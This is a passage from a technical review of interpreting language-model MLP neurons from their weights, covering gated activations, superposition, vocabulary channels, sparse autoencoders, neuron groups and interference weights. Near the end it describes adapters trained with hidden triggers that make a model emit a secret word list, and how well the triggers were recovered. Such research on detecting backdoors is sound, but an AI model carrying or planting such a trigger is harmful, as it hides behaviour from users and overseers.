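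The clearest pattern was in the 17.3% of cases where both inputs were negative. In many of these texts, "again" was the actual next word or a plausible one, for instance after "once". The stream already points towards "again", which makes both inputs negative. Swish turns the slightly negative gate input into a small negative number, and multiplying this by the other negative input gives a positive activation. The neuron therefore adds more of "again", although its weights are those of a neuron that depletes what it reads. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of the strongest activations overall would have missed them.

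The same neuron is also a real example of the sign symmetry. The 2025 paper describes it with w_in and w_out both reversed, so its output weights point away from "again" and its largest activation is 5.12 rather than −5.12.

GLUScope's data also show a strong negative correlation between the cosine of a neuron's w_in and w_out and how often its gate is open. The neurons that look most like strengtheners therefore often have closed gates, which reverse their effect. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) measured the combined effect in ten gated models. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons had a positive dot product between w_in and w_out, a much looser criterion than a cosine above 0.5. On a given token, 62% to 83% of gates were closed. Each strengthening neuron with a closed gate subtracts a little of what it reads, and together these neurons shrink most directions in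 the layer's input. On average, an MLP layer subtracted 15% to 46% of its input along a given direction, although it amplified between a fifth and a third of directions.

To test whether the negative part of Swish causes this, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing that part. Before this training, the vectors that neighbouring layers added to the stream tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine of −0.184. Afterwards the average was 0.021, compared with −0.170 in a copy that had the same extra training with Swish left intact. The altered model also predicted text somewhat worse, with a loss of 2.89 against 2.72.

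Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP shrinks the previous layer's contribution slightly less than it shrinks that same layer's contribution from a different token. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier interpretation by Patrawala and colleagues, who took the opposition between neighbouring layers as a sign that each layer selectively removes some of what the previous one adds. When a feature shrinks along a probe direction from one layer to the next, the shrinking may therefore have nothing to do with the feature. Before looking for neurons that erase it, it would be useful to measure how much random directions, and probe directions for unrelated features, shrink in the same layer.

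In GPT-2 and the small Pythia model tested, the shrinking comes instead from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights, as in Kearney's erase neurons. So gated and ungated neurons can behave similarly even when their weights have opposite signs.

Treating a closed gate as "off" would leave out the effects of small negative values, which can carry specific information too. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studies a small group of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. These neurons, especially in early layers, separate similar inputs by giving them very different negative values before the activation function, and the pairs they separate involve syntactic tokens. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also cite a 2026 result by Gerstner and three co-authors that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values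 are negative.

### What the comparison adds to probe projections

A probe can only find neurons related to a feature that somebody thought of and labelled. Comparing a neuron's input and output weights requires no labels or text, and it covers every neuron, including those that erase features nobody has named.

Using the two methods together can show what neither shows alone. For any probe direction p of length 1, the cosine between w_in and w_out is the product of their cosines with p, plus a contribution from the directions perpendicular to p. Suppose w_in and w_out each have a cosine of 0.3 with a probe for French, and a cosine of 0.6 with each other. French accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the 0.6, so the neuron strengthens French when its gate is open, but most of what it strengthens is something else. If the two cosines with the probe were 0.3 and −0.3, the neuron would weaken French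 while strengthening the rest.

But a researcher can't identify the "something else" from this comparison. Rotating all three of a neuron's vectors together changes which features they represent but leaves every cosine between them unchanged, so a neuron about French and a neuron about tax law can have identical cosines. To name the direction, a researcher still needs a probe, a token vector or examples of text.

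Even "strengthens what it reads" describes a direction, not a feature. In the earlier example, feature s lies along (1, 0) and disturbance t along (1, 1). A neuron whose linear input and output weights are both (1, 0) has a cosine of 1 between them, the purest case of enrichment. If s is 0, t is 3, and the gate is held open so that Swish gives 1, the linear input is 3 and the neuron adds (3, 0) to the stream. The input came entirely from t, but the output raises s from 0 to 3 and leaves t unchanged.

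## Neurons that carry several features, 2025 to 2026

All the readings described so far assume that it makes sense to interpret a single neuron. If a model stores its features in superposition, one neuron's weights can mix several of them, so a researcher can measure a cosine correctly and still give the neuron a misleading label. To address this, some recent work splits a neuron's weights into parts, and other work replaces single neurons with learned directions or groups of neurons. One team argues that single neurons are good enough.

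### Four features in three dimensions

Suppose a model stores four features in a three-dimensional stream, and a neuron has input weights w_in = (1, 0, 0):

| Feature | Direction | Cosine with w_in |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0.58 |
| Law | (1, −1, −1)/√3 | 0.58 |
| Chemistry | (−1, 1, −1)/√3 | −0.58 |
| Sport | (−1, −1, 1)/√3 | −0.58 |

The four directions are as far apart as they can be in three dimensions, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two. The neuron still has a sizeable cosine with all of them. French and legal text excite it equally, but a French text about chemistry gives it an input of zero.

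A researcher who had only a French probe would find the cosine of 0.58 and call this a French neuron. That cosine is unremarkable in three dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it would be 37 standard deviations above zero and look conclusive. The explained fraction gives some warning, because French accounts for only a third of the squared length of w_in, but it doesn't show what makes up the rest. If legal text is nine times as common as French text, about nine tenths of the neuron's activity is unrelated to French.

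More probes help, but they can still leave more than one description of a neuron. Adding the French and law directions gives a vector along w_in, and subtracting the chemistry and sport directions from zero gives the same vector. "French or law" and "not chemistry and not sport" therefore describe the neuron equally well. The weights can't show which of the four connections are useful to the model and which are side effects of the others.

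A neuron's input and output weights can suggest different features. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute value of each feature, and some of its neurons processed two features with unequal weights, for example input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2. The input weights have a cosine of 0.97 with the first feature, and the output weights have the same cosine with the second. This suggests that the neuron writes the second feature when the first is present, which is the opposite of what the task requires. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the first output but also adds 4 to the second. Another neuron cancels this error by strongly inhibiting the second output, and a final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

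### The illusion in BERT

Researchers who read activations instead of weights can make the same mistake. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer language model. On any one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to share a simple concept, but the concept changed from one dataset to another. (These "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole input, not hidden units of an MLP layer.)

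Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. The top texts for the toy neuron above would likewise all be about law in a collection of English court rulings, and all be in French in a collection of French novels. A limited set of probes has the same effect, because the researcher sees only the features that the set includes.

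The other cause is the geometry of BERT's vectors. Random directions also produced top sentences with an apparent theme. This is plausible if similar sentences have similar vectors, because the sentences furthest along any direction will then often resemble one another. A clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular, unless random directions give less clear themes. Geva and colleagues had used the same kind of control for lists of top tokens.

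### Splitting one neuron into vocabulary channels

Avrahamy and colleagues accept that most neurons are mixtures and try to separate the parts using the weights alone. Their method, ROTATE, relies on a statistic called kurtosis. For a weight vector w, let z be the list of its dot products with all the unembedding vectors, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The kurtosis is

average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

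It is 0 for a bell curve and large if a few tokens have extreme scores. Among 256,000 tokens, just ten that lie 20 standard deviations from the mean add about 6. Earlier researchers had picked out neurons that each promote a single concept, and the median neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. ROTATE therefore searches near w for vectors with high kurtosis:

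1. Start from a random vector h and reflect w in the plane perpendicular to h. This gives a vector v of the same length as w.
2. Adjust h by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(v, w), where λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and closeness to w.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", hide the tokens with the most extreme scores, and start again.

A single reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, so it doesn't limit the search. Without hiding tokens, nearly every run finds the same channel again. Avrahamy and colleagues ran 50 rounds per weight vector, which takes about four hours per layer of Gemma-2-2B on one graphics card.

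The channels could still be artefacts of the search, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains many high-kurtosis vectors at a moderate angle to w. Avrahamy and colleagues looked up each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's ranking of all 256,000 tokens. About 97% were outside the neuron's top 200, and their median rank was 122,302. They take this to mean that the channels reveal tokens that a direct projection misses. But randomly chosen tokens would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the token lists alone don't show that a channel is related to its neuron. The 50 channels together reproduce w almost perfectly, but this isn't strong evidence either, since the search rewards closeness to w.

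Tests on the neurons' behaviour are more convincing. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that matched it best. To measure faithfulness, a language model given another prompt wrote 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't, and a channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first group. To measure completeness, Avrahamy and colleagues took texts that strongly activated the neuron, found the best-matching channel for each, and asked a language model to pick that channel's description out of five, where the other four came from other neurons' channels.

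| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, best dictionary baseline | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, best dictionary baseline | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
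| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The channels contain information about their own neurons, but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The descriptions also drew on texts, so the scores don't measure how well someone could label a channel from its weights alone. The search for high kurtosis matters, because listing a neuron's top 50 tokens, hiding them and listing the next 50 scored only 0.10 for faithfulness on Gemma.

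Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the weights. When they removed a channel from a neuron's gate vector, the neuron's activation fell almost to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on the others. This difference partly follows from their method, because they had assigned each text to the channel that had the largest dot product with its residual stream. To test the output weights, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, then counted how often the model produced the channel's top tokens. Removing the channel reduced this count by 87% to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average.

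Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has two functions with opposite signs, which a single label would miss. Its activation is positive on computer code with comparisons and minus signs, reaching 2.76, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", reaching −4.53. The gate vector has one channel for words like "negative" and another for "until", and the linear input sets the activation's sign. Positive activations promote "negative" and "positive", and negative ones promote "wasn't", "until" and "wait". A probe for negation might have some cosine similarity with these weights, but it wouldn't reveal the two functions.

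Combining the channels also produces good overall descriptions. For neurons in Llama, a language model compared the ROTATE descriptions with labels based on the texts that activated each neuron most. It chose the ROTATE descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons on texts that ranked between 100th and 500th for activation. On the top 100 texts, ROTATE roughly tied with another baseline that used both top-activating texts and top tokens. Labels based on the strongest activations describe those activations well but can miss what a neuron does at moderate ones.

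ROTATE can only find features that line up with tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss neurons that track a token's position or regulate the model's confidence. It would probably also miss features whose probe directions had meaningless top tokens, such as the importance of a reasoning step.

### Learned dictionaries in place of probes

A sparse autoencoder can supply directions that nobody had to name in advance. It computes a strength for each dictionary feature and rebuilds the stream from the features:

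zᵢ = f(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, dᵢ its decoder vector, and c a constant vector. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero on any given text. The encoder vector works like a probe direction, and the decoder vector works roughly like an encoding direction. The argument above about probe and encoding directions implies that it is best to compare a neuron's input weights with decoder vectors and its output weights with encoder vectors.

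The dictionary baseline in the table works similarly, representing each neuron by the 15 dictionary features whose dot products with its weights are largest. It did much better than chance but worse than ROTATE. The chance level also matters more with this many directions. A dictionary eight times as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's stream has 32,768 features, so even a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.07 with one of them. The explained fraction no longer helps because it would be 100% for almost any vector.

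Dictionary features also come without labels. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) interpret them from their weights, as earlier researchers did with neurons. They take the dot products of a feature's encoder vector with the token embeddings to see which tokens activate it. They do the same with its decoder vector and the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. They call a feature "semantic" if its top tokens are spelled alike, have similar embeddings and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary.

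The decoder test classified about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B as semantic, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was near zero in the first layers and over 50% in the last, while the encoder test gave the reverse pattern. This fits the earlier point that early layers should be compared with the embeddings in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The trend across layers is more informative than the percentages, because Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median of one chosen layer, and a different choice would have given different shares.

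To test the labels, Liu and Deng set single features to zero on the text where each was most active and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature with a decoder vector of similar length, active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones. The way they chose the features almost guarantees a large direct effect on the top token, but the test confirms that later layers don't cancel it.

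Many of the other features may work by influencing attention. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by the matrices that the next layer's attention heads use to decide which tokens attend to which. Some features strongly affected what a position attends to. In each layer tested, removing one of them changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature, for the median pair. Such a feature can have a definite function even if its top tokens make no sense. The same calculation would work for a neuron's output weights and would cover some of the indirect effects that a list of promoted tokens leaves out.

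### Directions made of many neurons

A feature may also be spread over a group of neurons, none of which represents it well alone. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, look for such groups to erase knowledge of a topic from a model. They record the activations of all the neurons in a layer on many tokens and approximate the resulting table as a product of two matrices. One matrix lists the neurons in each group and their weights within it, and the other gives the non-negative strength of each group on each token. Each group is limited to 1% of the layer's neurons, or 93 in Gemma-2-2B.

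If the vector g contains the neurons' weights in a group, the group's joint directions in the residual stream are

joint input direction = g₁ w_in,₁ + g₂ w_in,₂ + …

joint output direction = g₁ w_out,₁ + g₂ w_out,₂ + …

These sums can be much easier to interpret than the individual neurons. Suppose 93 neurons each have a cosine of 0.2 with French, and the rest of their weights point in unrelated directions. The French parts add up to 93 × 0.2 = 18.6, while the unrelated parts largely cancel and leave a vector of length about 9.4. The sum then has a cosine of about 0.89 with French. In the toxicity experiments, tens of thousands of weakly aligned neurons produced most of the effect, which suggests that such weak contributions can matter.

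The joint input direction is an approximation, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron before the group's outputs add up. It also uses one input matrix, although the gated neurons in both models Suslik and colleagues studied use two.

Each group had two sets of tokens, the ones that activated it most and the ones its joint output direction promoted. A language model checked each set separately against the target topic. In Gemma, an average of 28 groups per topic passed the check with their activating tokens, compared with seven with their promoted tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 90 and 11. Looking only at promoted tokens would therefore have missed most of the groups that were active on the topic.

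Suslik and colleagues then removed the selected directions from the MLP weights, which left both models with about 44% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased topics, where guessing gives 25%. A simpler edit, adding noise to the embeddings of related tokens, left Gemma at 62% and Llama at 77%. But accuracy on neighbouring topics was also lower after removing the directions (70% and 75%) than after adding noise (88% and 91%), so the directions were relevant to the erased topics but not specific to them.

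Intervening on a direction that combines neurons can also mislead. Suppose neuron 1's activation differs by 2 between two runs but no later layer uses it, while neuron 2 has the same activation in both runs and strongly affects the output. Copying both activations from one run to the other does not change the output. But copying only the component along (1, 1) turns the difference of (2, 0) into a change of (1, 1), which alters neuron 2 and therefore the output. The direction then seems to carry the feature that differs between the runs, even though neuron 2 does not carry it.

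Makelov and colleagues warned of such illusions in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that seem good. They also argue that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because changing it has a large effect. Suslik and colleagues found their directions by factorising activations, which avoids that particular problem.

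### Overlaps that the model does not use

When a dictionary has thousands of directions, every neuron has non-zero cosines with most of them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) defines interference as a non-zero dot product between two feature directions. If a neuron's weights align with one feature, they also overlap with every feature that interferes with that feature, whether or not the overlap is useful.

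Suppose w_in points exactly along the French direction and has a cosine of 0.1 with the chemistry direction. In 4,096 dimensions, that is more than six standard deviations above the average for random directions. With a ReLU and a bias of −0.5, French at strength 3 gives an activation of 2.5. Chemistry at strength 3 contributes only 0.3, so the neuron stays off. Although the overlap is much larger than chance, chemistry affects the neuron's output only when French or several other overlapping features are also present. Ten features with the same overlap, each at strength 3, would activate the neuron as strongly as French does.

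Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between overlapping features. In alternating interference, only one of the two features is present, and the model has to identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model has to distinguish them from a single stronger feature. Small test networks tolerate alternating interference much better and tend to give overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together. A neuron's weights can therefore have high cosines with two features because those features are largely unrelated.

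In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe such unused connections as a central obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights. They study "virtual weights", the connections between features that result from multiplying a model's weight matrices. They had worked on attribution graphs, which trace a model's behaviour on one text, mainly to avoid interference weights, since a connection from a feature absent on that text contributes nothing.

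In a 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson then looked for interference weights in a tiny trained language model. They removed individual virtual weights and measured the effect on the loss. At every weight size, they found both helpful weights, whose removal raises the loss, and harmful ones, whose removal lowers it. Keeping only the largest weights would therefore include some harmful ones and leave out some helpful ones. Ranking neurons by cosine could have the same problem.

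Measuring effects works better, at least in toy models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranks the virtual weights of a small network by estimated importance and sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero. With the best ranking, the loss fell below that of the intact network, which means the method had mostly removed harmful weights.

However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap isn't always noise. When features tend to occur together, overlapping directions can help a model reconstruct them, because each feature is evidence for the others. If a neuron for wine also responds weakly to France, the overlap might improve the model's predictions. Measuring the change in loss after removing that component of the weights would help show whether it does, which the size of the cosine can't establish.

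### The case for single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. A circuit is the part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers often build circuits from dictionary features because they expect circuits of neurons to be far too large. Arora and colleagues blame this expectation on unfair comparisons in earlier work, which tested the coordinates of the MLP layer's output instead of neuron activations. Those coordinates have no special meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates.

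Their main test was subject-verb agreement, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They estimated each neuron's effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They scored the circuit by its faithfulness:

(logit difference with the circuit − difference with every neuron fixed) / (difference in the full model − difference with every neuron fixed)

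About 200 neurons were enough for a score near 1, and fixing only those neurons removed almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits of dictionary features needed about as many units. This result depended on a better estimate of each neuron's effect. With the usual method, integrated gradients, neurons did somewhat worse than dictionary features. The improved method replaces each nonlinearity with a linear function that gives the same output on the given text, then multiplies the neuron's activation, or its change between two texts, by the resulting gradient.

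Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

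These results show that a small number of neurons can control a specific behaviour, but not that each has only one meaning. In a set of similar sentences about subjects and verbs, most other features hardly vary, so a neuron that also responded to law or chemistry would look like a pure grammar neuron, just as neuron 221 looked simple on any single dataset. The contrast with toxicity may also come from the task, since choosing between "is" and "are" is a much narrower behaviour than avoiding offensive text.

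Still, unlike neurons, dictionaries reproduce the model's activations imperfectly and may split one concept into several features. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any new dictionary method with neurons. They add that their own circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

A neuron may also seem to carry several features because it represents one concept that people don't recognise. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that responds both to a system getting warmer and to two gases mixing. Someone who had never heard of entropy might think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

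Goodfire's *Interpreting LM parameters* describes another option, parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into learned components that need not match single neurons, attention heads or layers. The components are trained so that the model still works on a given input when any combination of the components it doesn't need for that input is removed. This should keep the method from splitting one function into many near-copies.

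### Writing text for a direction

Whichever unit researchers study, they end up with directions to label. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) describe a method that generates example texts for a given direction instead of searching for them in a corpus. They fine-tuned a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction v as input and write a short text. They ran the text through the original model and scored it by the highest cosine similarity between v and the residual stream at any token. They used reinforcement learning to train the copy to raise this score.

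Such a text is easier to check than a description in words, because one can run the original model on it. For 334 steering vectors with known concepts, a judge shown eight of these texts picked the right concept from ten options 96% of the time, compared with 61% for texts found by searching 10 million tokens. Sets of eight texts activated 89% of the dictionary features tested.

None of the paper's four applications uses the weights of a model's own neurons; the closest is a test on rank-1 adapters, small additions to a model that each have one vector for reading from the stream and one for writing to it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained 48 adapters to produce a secret list of words after a trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary word such as "violin", 69% of the texts generated from the read direction named it, compared with 49% for corpus search. None of the generated texts named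 the trigger when it was a three-digit number. These figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better. With both signs pooled, the 69% falls to 35%.

The score should suit neurons' input weights. In a model with RMSNorm, which divides the stream by a multiple of its length, a neuron's input before the bias is proportional to the cosine between the stream and the neuron's input weights, with the norm's scaling folded in. A text with a high score should therefore strongly drive the neuron or, if the neuron is gated, give a large dot product with one of its two input vectors. For output weights, a high-scoring text would show when the stream already points in their direction, not what later layers do with the neuron's output.

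A method that maximises the cosine would still mislead readers about neurons that carry several features. For the toy neuron at the start of this section, a French text and a legal text each have a cosine of 0.58 with w_in, but a French legal text has a cosine of 1. The method would therefore produce French legal texts, and a reader would conclude that the neuron needs both features, when either one is enough. Running the model on French texts and legal texts separately would correct the mistake.
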